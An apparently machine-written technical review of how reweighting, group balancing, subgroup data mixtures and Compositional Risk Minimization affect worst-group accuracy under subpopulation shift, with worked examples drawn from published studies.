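Weights can change the result when a model is too simple to fit every group. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. The line must miss some points, and the weights determine which ones.

The same can happen with a rare attribute. Suppose a small model can learn only one of two rules. The first is right on 95% of indoor photographs and 75% of outdoor ones, and the second is right on 90% of both. On the imbalanced collection, the first rule has an accuracy of 93%, so ordinary training selects it. Group weights count indoor and outdoor photographs equally, which lowers the first rule's weighted accuracy to 85%. The model then learns the second rule, and worst-group accuracy rises by 15 points. Such a trade-off seldom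 arises on the training data of a ResNet-50 or a BERT model, although it might if the model is heavily regularised.

Reweighting can also correct a dependence between attribute and class, such as the one in MultiNLI. Even so, Sagawa and colleagues found that sampling all groups equally often on MultiNLI gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for GroupDRO. Average accuracy also fell, from 82.8% to 81.2%. They suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Balancing the six groups gives a sixth of the total weight to the smallest group, which has 1,521 examples. This alone limits the effective sample size to $36\times1{,}521\approx55{,}000$ out of 206,175.

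Balancing can still help on MultiNLI. In SubpopBench, resampling by group beat ERM by 5.5 points on this dataset, although the models were chosen using the test set. The effect of balancing therefore seems to depend a good deal on tuning.

### Networks that fit every training example

Weights lose their influence for a different reason when a network classifies all its training examples correctly and training continues. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the network keeps lowering it by making its scores larger. For an example that the network already gets right by a margin $m$, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. A weight nine times as large has the same effect as a slightly smaller margin:

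$$9e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log 9)}\approx e^{-(m-2.2)}.$$

A difference of 2.2 can move the boundary between the classes a long way when typical margins are around 3, but hardly moves it once margins have grown to 100. Soudry and colleagues showed that training a linear model on linearly separable data brings its boundary closer to the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how often they occur.

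Byrd and Lipton tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from the unweighted one on this measure. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random seed.

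Reweighting still made no meaningful difference when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class of cat and dog photographs. They added this noise because clear photographs leave little uncertainty about the class, so the optimum could be the same with any weights. With the flipped labels, an ideal classifier should assign every image to the favoured class once the weight ratio exceeds 19 to 1. The network memorised the wrong labels instead.

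A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, since it stops the scores from growing indefinitely. The effect was not restored by dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit the scores. Removing examples from one class also clearly changed the predictions, because removed examples no longer constrain the boundary.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains these observations. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in GroupDRO. The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Weights change the combination, but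 the parameters can still move only in directions that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits all the labels, so every weighting that brings the training error to zero produces the same model.

Zhai and colleagues prove similar results for very wide networks with squared loss and for linear classifiers. They also show that L2 regularisation makes a difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. For squared loss, if the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions of a very wide network are within roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those from plain ERM.

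The experiments by Sagawa and colleagues are mostly consistent with this. With ordinary settings on CelebA, both ERM and GroupDRO fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a strong L2 penalty, ERM scored 37.8% and GroupDRO 86.7%. With early stopping, they scored 25.0% and 88.3%. On Waterbirds, however, GroupDRO reached 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM, even though both classified every training image correctly. The weights can still matter after a model classifies every training example correctly, because training may end long before the model reaches its limit.

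Training can take a long time to reach that limit. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes through the data before BERT's predictions settled under the more extreme weights, whereas people usually fine-tune it for three or four. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows how weights affect learning before then. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the common classes by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

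In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of its signal in the labels, and the signal is about $\sqrt{R}$ times stronger for classes that are $R$ times more common. Reweighting evens out these times but doesn't change the solution that training eventually reaches. The model covers only classes, but if features specific to outdoor photographs behaved like those of a rare class, a network would learn them about $\sqrt{9}=3$ times later than the indoor ones. Reweighting could then help under attribute imbalance by making the network learn them sooner, but the benefit would be temporary.

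Last layers are a partial exception, because they often have fewer parameters than training examples and cannot fit them all. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights do work there, but that the usual ones are too weak. For two classes with normally distributed features and squared loss, the weight that equalises the error rates is

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},$$

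where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rare and the common class, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data and $\delta=0.1$, its weight should be 17 instead of the usual 9. For $\delta$ above 0.2, no weight equalises the errors. When the classes are equal in size, the formula gives a weight of 1 for any $\delta$, so under pure attribute imbalance there is again no class bias to remove.

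Stromberg and colleagues recommend stronger weights than usual, while Holstege and colleagues mostly recommend weaker ones. Their advice differs partly because Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of the worst class, while Holstege and colleagues' regression analysis minimises average loss on the test data.

None of this explains why reweighting helped under some shifts in SubpopBench but not others. Without attribute labels, reweighting by class raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 73.7% on CheXpert and from 57.6% to 69.6% on CelebA. If perfect fitting had made the weights ineffective, reweighting would have failed on these datasets too. It lost 1.6 points on MIMIC-CXR, which also consists of chest X-rays, with the same ResNet-50 network. Training on MIMIC-CXR was also fairly short, since 30,000 steps with the default batch of 108 images amount to about 11 passes through the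 data. The weights could still influence the network, but the nearly equal classes in MIMIC-CXR gave them almost nothing to correct.

### Balancing the features and the last layer separately

Weights might still help a network learn better features for the rare group. Yang and colleagues tested this by training the representation and the last layer separately. For each part, they compared balanced sampling and reweighting with ordinary training (ERM), then averaged worst-group accuracy over the datasets with the same dominant shift. The table shows the change from ERM in percentage points.

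| Dominant shift | Balanced representation | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, almost all the benefit came from the last layer. This supports the view of Kirichenko and colleagues that ERM already learns the necessary features but combines them badly. Under attribute imbalance, only the balanced representation helped. Yang and colleagues call this a notable gain and conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts.

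A gain of 1.1 points is weak support for that conclusion. In the main comparison, ERM's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation between seeds of 2.3 points on MultiNLI, 1.2 on CivilComments and 0.2 on MIMIC-CXR. Suppose the average covers these three datasets, with three seeds for each and a similar spread for the balanced models. The difference between two such averages then has a standard error of

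$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2.3^2+1.2^2+0.2^2}{3}}\approx0.7,$$

so the gain is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. The changes of 8.1 and 11.9 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

It is also unclear whether the experiment balanced the rare attribute. Unless Yang and colleagues state otherwise, their results are for training without attribute labels. The experiment would then have balanced the classes instead, which are already nearly equal in MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. If so, the result of 0.0 for the last layer would follow from the class sizes and would not be evidence about the features, and the gain of 1.1 would have to come from chance or from the unequal classes in CivilComments.

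The results for CRT, which retrains only the last layer, support the same conclusion. Across the three datasets, CRT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 points without attribute labels and 4.5 points with them. The reported gain of 0.0 points is closer to the average without labels.

These gains also show that ERM features can support better worst-group accuracy than ERM's last layer achieves. Training the whole network with group resampling or reweighting beat CRT by only 0.8 points on average over the three datasets. All these models were chosen by their test-set results, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain, but a large benefit from balanced features seems unlikely.

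GroupDRO provides the best evidence against this explanation. With attribute labels, it beat CRT by 5.3 points on MultiNLI and 3.4 on MIMIC-CXR, although it scored 0.5 points lower on CivilComments. On MIMIC-CXR, most of its gain came with lower accuracy on other groups, and a different last layer might have had the same effect. The lead on MultiNLI is harder to explain this way, but GroupDRO differs from CRT both in training the whole network and in setting its group weights from losses instead of group sizes. Running GroupDRO on frozen ERM features would show which difference matters.

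Even a clear failure of balanced last layers would not prove that the features are bad. If a rare attribute creates no bias, a balanced last layer has nothing to correct, whatever the quality of the features. Under attribute generalisation, there are no examples of the missing groups to reweight, so the two losses of 0.4 points also don't show whether the features are good or bad.

A direct test would fit the same kind of last layer to ERM features and to features from a network trained on many outdoor photographs, using a large balanced sample, and compare the results. Kirichenko and colleagues came close to this with their test on grey backgrounds for Waterbirds, but that test concerned a spurious correlation. For a rare attribute, the result will depend on whether the features that separate cats from dogs indoors also separate them outdoors.

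## When does more data from a rare subgroup raise its accuracy?

More data from a rare subgroup often does little for its accuracy, even though new examples, unlike weights, add new information. A subgroup here means all the examples with one attribute value, such as all outdoor photographs, whatever their class. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chest X-ray model on training sets with different proportions of women and men. As the share of one sex rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on that sex rose by only 0.4 points on average. For skin images from different sources, the same change in a source's share raised accuracy on that source by 12.9 points. Their explanation is that a subgroup's share of the data matters only if the model represents that subgroup differently from the rest.

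### What one subgroup learns from the others

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, separate the value of a subgroup's own data from the value of data in general. They model the loss on subgroup $g$ as

$$\text{loss}_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the subgroup, $n$ is the total number, and $\delta_g$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If indoor photographs show everything a model needs to know about outdoor ones, $\sigma_g$ is zero and only the total matters. If the model has to learn each setting separately, $\tau_g$ is zero.

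The formula also gives the best mixture for a fixed number of examples. If subgroup $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population, the lowest average loss comes from a training share of

$$\alpha_g^*=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

Suppose 10% of the population's photographs are outdoor, $\sigma_g$ is the same for both settings and $p=1$. The best training set then has $\sqrt{0.1}/(\sqrt{0.1}+\sqrt{0.9})=25\%$ outdoor photographs, which is more than their share of the population but less than half. If $\sigma_g$ is zero for both settings, every mixture is equally good.

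Rolf and colleagues fitted this model to five datasets and found both kinds of subgroup. In one task, a network classified small pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they move by air or on land. The fitted exponent for animals was 0.47 and the term for the total was close to zero, so five times as many animals would roughly halve the error on animals. In a task that used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the exponent for women was 0.018. Five times as many women, in a training set of the same size, would lower the error on women by less than 3%. Rolf and colleagues warn that such estimates are unstable, but the difference between these two exponents is large.

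Average loss changed little over a wide range of subgroup mixtures and rose sharply only when a subgroup's share fell below about 10% for the animals and 20% for older patients in a set of skin images. GroupDRO and importance weighting helped most when one subgroup was nearly absent, but they helped less than a better mixture would have. Rolf and colleagues prove that when weights make up for a poor mixture, some other mixture gives the same expected loss with less variance.

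Finding the best mixture in advance is difficult. Rolf and colleagues estimated it for book reviews from pilot samples of 5,000. Training on the estimated mixtures gave a lower worst-subgroup loss on average than training on equal shares, without a higher average loss. But the recommended share of one genre in a new training set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilot samples.

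More data can also reduce performance. In one training set of 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a single source and were all benign. Training without those images raised the AUROC on the other sources from 89.0 to 90.5.

### A bound based on the model's features

Rolf and colleagues have to train many models to find out whether a subgroup needs its own data. Alloula and colleagues propose looking at the features of a single pretrained model instead. Their latent separation hypothesis is that a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data matters to the extent that the model's features separate it from the other subgroups within each class.

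They prove part of this hypothesis for a simple case. There are two classes and two subgroups, the features $Z$ stay fixed, and only the last layer is trained. Two training sets differ only in the shares of the subgroups, and the test set is the same for both. Accuracy means the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Suppose that, for each class $y$, the total variation distance between the subgroups' features is at most $\varepsilon$:

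$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(Z\mid Y=y,A=0),\;P(Z\mid Y=y,A=1)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

Then the accuracies of the two resulting models on subgroup $a$ satisfy

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a-\mathrm{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}'$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''$ are their overall accuracies.

A last layer labels a photograph "cat" if its features fall in a certain region. If indoor and outdoor cats have similar features, similar proportions of them fall in that region, so accuracy on outdoor cats is within $\varepsilon$ of accuracy on all cats. This holds for both last layers, which gives the $2\varepsilon$ in the bound. If $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the two layers differ by one point in overall accuracy, their accuracies on outdoor photographs differ by at most 11 points, however many outdoor photographs the training set contains.

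The bound limits the effect of more data when separation is low, but it does not guarantee an effect when separation is high. For example, a feature that responds to daylight could completely separate outdoor photographs from indoor ones, while a single rule could still tell cats from dogs in both settings. The claim that separated subgroups need their own data therefore rests on experiments.

### Eleven mixtures for every attribute

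Alloula and colleagues first trained a model on a random sample of each dataset. They then fine-tuned it on 11 training sets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They ran each mixture nine times, using three first-stage models and three random splits of the data. Because the size was fixed, adding examples from one subgroup meant removing others. In a dataset of indoor and outdoor photographs, for example, each added outdoor photograph would replace an indoor one. If outdoor accuracy stayed flat, that would mean both kinds of photograph were equally useful for it, and more data of either kind could still raise it.

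The first test of the hypothesis used handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The features separated digits below five from the rest, but they separated the two colours little more than they separated random halves of the data. As the hypothesis predicts, the mix of colours hardly affected accuracy, while accuracy on either range of digits fell sharply as that range's share of the data approached zero. The colours and the digit ranges were equally common, equally balanced by class and equally easy for the first model, so these properties cannot explain the difference.

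The other three datasets were MIMIC-CXR (detecting fluid around the lungs), HAM10000 (images of skin lesions) and Civil Comments. Accuracy slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 points as the subgroup's share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives the slopes in points, averaged over the two subgroups, when the whole network was fine-tuned.

| Dataset | Attribute | Share of the smaller subgroup (%) | Gain from 0% to 100% (points) |
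|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Random split | 50 | 0.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race (White or not) | 34 | −0.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Language (English or not) | 12 | 0.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 49 | 0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Portable or fixed scanner | 46 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Frontal or side view | 35 | 3.4 |
| HAM10000 | Random split | 47 | −1.0 |
| HAM10000 | Sex | 46 | 5.8 |
| HAM10000 | Location on the body | 38 | 8.2 |
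| HAM10000 | Source of the image | 38 | 12.9 |
| Civil Comments | Random split | 50 | 0.8 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions gender | 20 | 2.3 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions religion | 16 | 3.1 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions race | 9 | 3.7 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 3 | 9.4 |

The random splits indicate noise of about one point on HAM10000 and Civil Comments. When only the last layer was trained, as the theorem assumes, no average gain exceeded 2.0 points.

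Alloula and colleagues conclude that rarity, low initial accuracy and class imbalance do not reliably predict which subgroups benefit. This holds across the three datasets together, but not within each one. On Civil Comments, subgroups with low initial accuracy benefited more (the correlation with the slope of the loss was 0.93), and class imbalance was an equally strong predictor (−0.95). The four kinds of identity in the table are also in exact order of rarity. On MIMIC-CXR, initial accuracy was again a significant predictor. The usual advice to collect more data where a model does badly would have worked well for Civil Comments, but not for the skin images.

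The MIMIC-CXR results are directly relevant to SubpopBench, whose attribute for this dataset combines race and gender. If replacing every X-ray of one sex with X-rays of the other barely changes accuracy, reweighting the existing ones is unlikely to achieve more. This fits the finding that GroupDRO's gain on MIMIC-CXR was mostly redistribution between groups. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different diagnoses and networks, and dividing patients into White and non-White could hide differences between smaller groups.

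Setting a subgroup's share to 0% resembles attribute generalisation, except that the first-stage model had already seen both subgroups. Alloula and colleagues therefore also trained models from scratch without one subgroup. Accuracy on the missing subgroup again fell more when the features separated the two subgroups more clearly.

### How strong is the evidence for separation?

Separation correlated with sensitivity on all three real datasets. When the whole network was fine-tuned or trained from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. But each dataset has only a few attributes. HAM10000 has five, including the random split, and with five points a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

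The measurements also don't match the theorem, which requires the distance between the joint distributions of all the features. Alloula and colleagues instead measured the distance for one feature at a time and averaged the results. The joint distance can be much larger than this average, so the bounds they calculate, mostly below 25 points, are not guarantees. Small samples cause the opposite error by making subgroups look more different than they are. On HAM10000, even random halves of the data had a measured distance above 0.25.

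To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model to reduce separation, using a penalty on the distance between the average features of frontal and side views within each class. The measured separation of five attributes fell from 0.995 to 0.87 on average, and the accuracy slope fell from 1.0 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the slope may have disappeared because the model became worse in general. The result also doesn't follow from the theorem, which allows accuracy to change by any amount at a distance of 0.87. Alloula and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

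Alloula and colleagues ran the most practical test on two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, whose features separated X-rays by view and type of scanner more than by age, ethnicity or gender. They therefore predicted that balancing the views and scanners would help most. Doing so raised accuracy on those subgroups by two to three points, while balancing gender or race had little effect. A developer could measure this separation before deciding which images to collect, although that requires attribute labels for a sample of the data.

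These gains probably overstate how much more data would help a subgroup that already makes up 10% of the training set. In an additional experiment with CheXagent, the gain of about three points was relative to a training set with no images from the subgroup. In the earlier experiments, the loss changed about twice as fast near shares of 0% and 100% as over the whole range. The first images from a missing subgroup therefore help more than those that raise its share from 10% to 50%.

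### Sex balance in medical images

Medical studies disagree about whether balanced data make a model equally accurate for women and men. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) argue that gender balance in the training data is important in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) varied the proportion of women in two chest X-ray datasets, NIH and CheXpert, and found that imbalance was not the only cause of the accuracy gap between women and men. According to Alloula and colleagues, accuracy on women in that study sometimes stayed the same or even fell as the proportion of women rose.

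One possible reason is that some images are harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can shadow part of the lungs, which makes X-rays of women harder to interpret even for radiologists. In the model by Rolf and colleagues, this would raise $\delta_g$, the loss that no amount of data removes. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation and found that factors specific to each dataset mattered more than anatomy. More X-rays of women would not necessarily correct for those factors either.

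The results of Alloula and colleagues suggest that there is no general answer when the attribute is sex. Changing the share of each sex in the training data made almost no difference on MIMIC-CXR but a 5.8-point difference on HAM10000. Weng and colleagues note that simple balancing often reduces gaps more than other methods, but doesn't remove them. Balancing is therefore a reasonable first attempt, but a remaining gap is not evidence that the model needs more data from the same patients.

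### What balancing corrects

Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing competes well with more complicated methods. This does not contradict the flat results above, because balancing can do two different things. It can give a model more examples of a rare subgroup, and it can remove an association between attribute and class. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study the second. They weight each example by

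$$\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)},$$

which makes class and attribute independent without changing how common either is. In the spurious-correlation collection (450/50/50/450), an outdoor cat gets a weight of $0.5\times0.5/0.05=5$. In the attribute-imbalance collection (450/50/450/50), its weight is $0.5\times0.1/0.05=1$, as is every other weight. By this definition, the imbalanced collection is already balanced.

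Removing the association between attribute and class is not always enough. Schrouff and colleagues prove that a model trained on the balanced data is optimal, and performs equally well however strongly attribute and class are associated at test, if the balanced data meet two conditions. The features of the class must contain all the useful information about it, and within each class they must not depend on the attribute. The second condition resembles low latent separation, but it applies only to the features of the class rather than to everything the network represents.

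One experiment tested these conditions on handwritten digits with a coloured strip that usually matched the class. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. Worst-group accuracy was only 55.5% when the images contained a second clue that the balancing did not cover, and zero when the colour depended on class and attribute together. A rare setting could cause a similar problem if the animals themselves looked different there, for example because their coats changed in winter.

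Balancing only the classes can also make an attribute less balanced. Suppose a collection has 250 photographs of cats, all taken outdoors, and 750 of dogs, 250 of them taken outdoors, so that half of all the photographs are outdoor ones. Giving the two classes equal total weight raises the outdoor share to two thirds, because it shifts weight to the cat photographs, which are all outdoor ones.

### Unequal mixtures that match balance

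Pan and colleagues tested how close to equal in size the groups need to be. For each of four datasets, they trained models on 343 mixtures of two classes and two attribute values. They varied the share of one class, and the share of each class in which the attribute matched the label, from 12.5% to 87.5%. Every mixture contained all four groups, each making up at least 1.6% of the data.

Many unequal mixtures did as well as the balanced one. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, the best 34 of 343 mixtures had adjusted accuracies between 95.9% and 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for equal groups. Each mixture was run only once, so some of these results will have been lucky. When Pan and colleagues repeated top mixtures with three seeds, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%. This is good evidence that unequal mixtures can match the balanced one, but weaker evidence that they beat it.

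Pan and colleagues also use their Gaussian model to decide which groups to enlarge. They estimate from one trained network how clearly the class and the attribute show in its features, then calculate which small change to the mixture of groups would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. They compared this method with moving straight towards equal groups, using three starting mixtures on each of the four datasets. After 15 steps, their method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. However, they chose starting mixtures where the model predicted a large advantage, and all three had very unequal classes. Under pure attribute imbalance, the calculated gradient of adjusted accuracy is zero, because the model's ideal learner does as well as it would on balanced data.

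One resampling experiment shows what the method changes. The original training set had 9,000 images, with only 28 in the smallest group. In the table, the first two groups belong to one class and the last two to the other. The second and fourth groups have the rarer background.

| Training set | Group sizes | Adjusted accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124 / 28 / 6,404 / 1,444 | 76.6 | 37.6 |
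| Images repeated until groups are equal | 6,404 / 6,404 / 6,404 / 6,404 | 76.8 | 36.6 |
| Images repeated to reach the calculated target | 5,799 / 857 / 6,404 / 811 | 82.1 | 54.1 |
| Images removed to reach the calculated target | 190 / 28 / 209 / 27 | 90.1 | 84.8 |

Making the groups equal did not improve the worst group's accuracy, while the calculated target raised it from 36.6% to 54.1%. The target makes the classes nearly equal in size and gives them similar proportions of the rarer background, 13% in one and 11% in the other. Overall, that background falls from 16% to 12% of the data. The target is therefore close to pure attribute imbalance, because it nearly removes the class imbalance and the association between class and background but leaves one background rare.

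Making the groups equal also required repeating each of the 28 images about 229 times, compared with 31 times for the calculated target. So much repetition probably led the network to memorise those images, in line with the loss of effective sample size under large weights. Removing images worked better still, even though it left only 454. (Pan and colleagues also report a result for removing images until the groups are equal, but its worst-group accuracy, 83.7%, is higher than its adjusted accuracy, 77.7%, which is impossible.)

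This is a single experiment on synthetic images, but it shows that the advice to balance a dataset can be too broad. It may be worth equalising the classes and removing the association between class and background even when it isn't worth making the backgrounds equally common. If the features show that the rare setting needs its own examples, a developer has to collect more from that setting.

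## Can a model learn a combination that is absent from training?

A model can learn to recognise a combination it has never seen, such as outdoor cats, but the training data alone cannot ensure that it does. Reweighting cannot ensure it either, because a group with no examples has no loss to weight. Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), which Mahajan and colleagues published in 2025, adds an assumption about how classes and attributes combine. When they removed one group from the training data, CRM's average worst-group accuracy was 1.4 to 14 points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the dataset. The assumption doesn't help with attribute values that never occur in training.

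### An absent group has no loss

Every reweighting method minimises a sum over the groups that have training examples:

$$L(f)=\sum_{g:\,n_g>0}w_g\,L_g(f),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. GroupDRO minimises the largest $L_g$ instead, but over the same groups. In the collection with a missing combination (500/0/250/250), the loss on outdoor cats appears in neither objective.

We can compare two rules for labelling this collection. The animal rule labels every photograph by the animal in it. The setting rule does the same indoors, but labels every outdoor animal a dog.

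| Group | Training photographs | Accuracy of the animal rule (%) | Accuracy of the setting rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Cats outdoors | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Dogs indoors | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Dogs outdoors | 250 | 100 | 100 |

Both rules have zero loss on all the training photographs, so they tie under any weights and under GroupDRO. More photographs from the same three groups would not separate them. If people used the word "dog" for outdoor cats, the training data would be the same, but the setting rule would be correct. A preference for the animal rule therefore has to come from something other than these photographs, such as the design of the network, its pretraining or an explicit assumption.

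Blurred photographs make the problem worse because every outdoor animal in the collection is a dog, so the setting rule is the better guide when the animal is hard to see. Giving the three groups that have examples equal total weight would mean weighting each indoor cat by 0.67 and each dog by 1.33. For a blurred indoor photograph, these weights lower the best probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.5. For a blurred outdoor photograph, it stays at zero because there are no outdoor cats to weight. The weights also raise the dogs' share of the total from half to two thirds, which makes the model less likely to predict "cat" overall.

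A developer could remove the false clue by giving outdoor dogs a weight of zero. The model would then learn to tell cats from dogs using only indoor photographs, where both occur. But it would no longer see any outdoor scenes, so the background of an outdoor cat would be a new attribute value instead of a familiar one in a new pairing, and both rules would still fit the training data.

A network may still learn the animal rule, and so classify outdoor cats correctly, because that rule is easier to represent. But the weighted loss doesn't favour it, so accuracy on the missing group can be high or low for reasons that the training objective doesn't control.

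### Twenty-three missing pairings in NICO++

The NICO++ dataset can be used to test this question with real photographs. The cut-off of 75 images per pairing is the sum of the 25 images that Yang and colleagues set aside for validation and the 50 for testing. With this cut-off, 337 of the 360 pairings are in the training set, and the other 23 are only in the validation and test sets.

DFR fits its last layer to validation data that includes examples of these 23 pairings, but with attribute labels its worst-group accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 37.6% for ERM. Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods on 11 pretrained networks, again with attribute labels. DFR did worse on eight, equally well on two and better on one. In the most extreme case, worst-group accuracy was 39.5% with ERM and 4.0% with DFR.

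Yang and colleagues do not explain this result, but a shortage of data is a likely cause. The validation set has 8,726 images. With 25 per pairing it would have 9,000, so some pairings must have fewer. If the smallest group had ten images, DFR's usual subsampling would leave 60 per class, too few to reliably fit the 2,048 weights per class in the last layer of a ResNet-50. Without attribute labels, DFR balances classes instead of groups and can keep up to 150 images per class, which may explain why it did better than ERM in that setting.

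DFR's failure therefore suggests that a few examples per pairing are not enough to fit a new last layer for 60 classes. We can infer little from it about whether ERM features can represent the missing pairings.

### How Compositional Risk Minimization works

CRM assumes that the probability of an image, given its class and attribute, has the form

$$p(x\mid y,a)=\frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\exp\big(-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)\big).$$

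The energies $E_1$ and $E_2$ measure how badly an image fits a description. In Waterbirds, $E_1(x,\text{waterbird})$ is low if the image looks like a waterbird, and $E_2(x,\text{land})$ is low if the background looks like land. The normaliser $Z(y,a)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each energy can be almost any function of the image, but there is no energy for a particular pairing of bird and background, so the model can't include a feature that only waterbirds on land have.

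This restriction lets three groups determine the fourth. Suppose the training data have no waterbirds on land. Taking logarithms and cancelling the energies that occur twice gives

$$\log p(x\mid \text{waterbird, land})=\log p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})-\log p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})+\log p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})+C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the image. Subtracting the second term from the first removes the landbird and leaves the difference between land and water. Adding that difference to a waterbird on water puts the bird on land.

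Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-dimensional example. Each group has a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each direction, centred on one of the four corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$. If the first coordinate represents the type of bird, with $-1$ for a waterbird, and the second represents the background, with $-1$ for land, then the missing group, waterbirds on land, is centred on $(-1,-1)$.

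Leaving out a shared constant, an image at exactly that point has a log-probability of $-2$ under landbirds on land, $-4$ under landbirds on water and $-2$ under waterbirds on water. For waterbirds on land, the formula gives $-2-(-4)+(-2)=0$, which is the correct value at the centre of a group. If the three groups are equally common in training, the best classifier for the training data gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.47 and so predicts "landbird". With the fourth group restored and all four equally common, the probability of "waterbird" is 0.88.

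Estimating $p(x\mid y,a)$ for real photographs would require $Z(y,a)$, an integral over all possible images. CRM avoids this by training a classifier in four steps:

1. Count the share $\hat p(y,a)$ of each combination in the training data.
2. Train a network to predict the class and the attribute together. Its score for each combination in the training data is

$$s(y,a)=-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)+\log\hat p(y,a)-B(y,a),$$

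where $B(y,a)$ is a bias that the network learns.

3. Calculate a new bias $B^*(y,a)$ for every combination, including the missing ones.
4. For a test image, replace $B$ with $B^*$ and the training shares with equal shares for all combinations. Turn the scores into probabilities, then add up the probabilities for each class over the attribute values.

The energies come from a single linear layer with one output for each class and one for each attribute value, so 66 outputs are enough to score all 360 pairings in NICO++.

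Replacing the training shares with equal shares in the last step is the log-prior correction. A missing combination has a training share of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so without the correction no image could receive that label. Equal shares give every combination the same prior. This resembles the correction for class counts in balanced softmax, but it applies to combinations.

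The bias stands in for $\log Z(y,a)$, which depends on how well the class and the attribute go together. Few images fit both "penguin" and "autumn", so the combined energy is high for almost every image and $Z$ is small. Without a correction, the model would predict that pairing too rarely. The network can't learn the bias of a missing combination from examples, so CRM calculates it from the $n$ training images of the other groups:

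$$B^*(y,a)=\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-E_1(x_i,y)-E_2(x_i,a)}}{\sum_{(y',a')\,\text{seen}}\hat p(y',a')\,e^{-E_1(x_i,y')-E_2(x_i,a')-B(y',a')}}.$$

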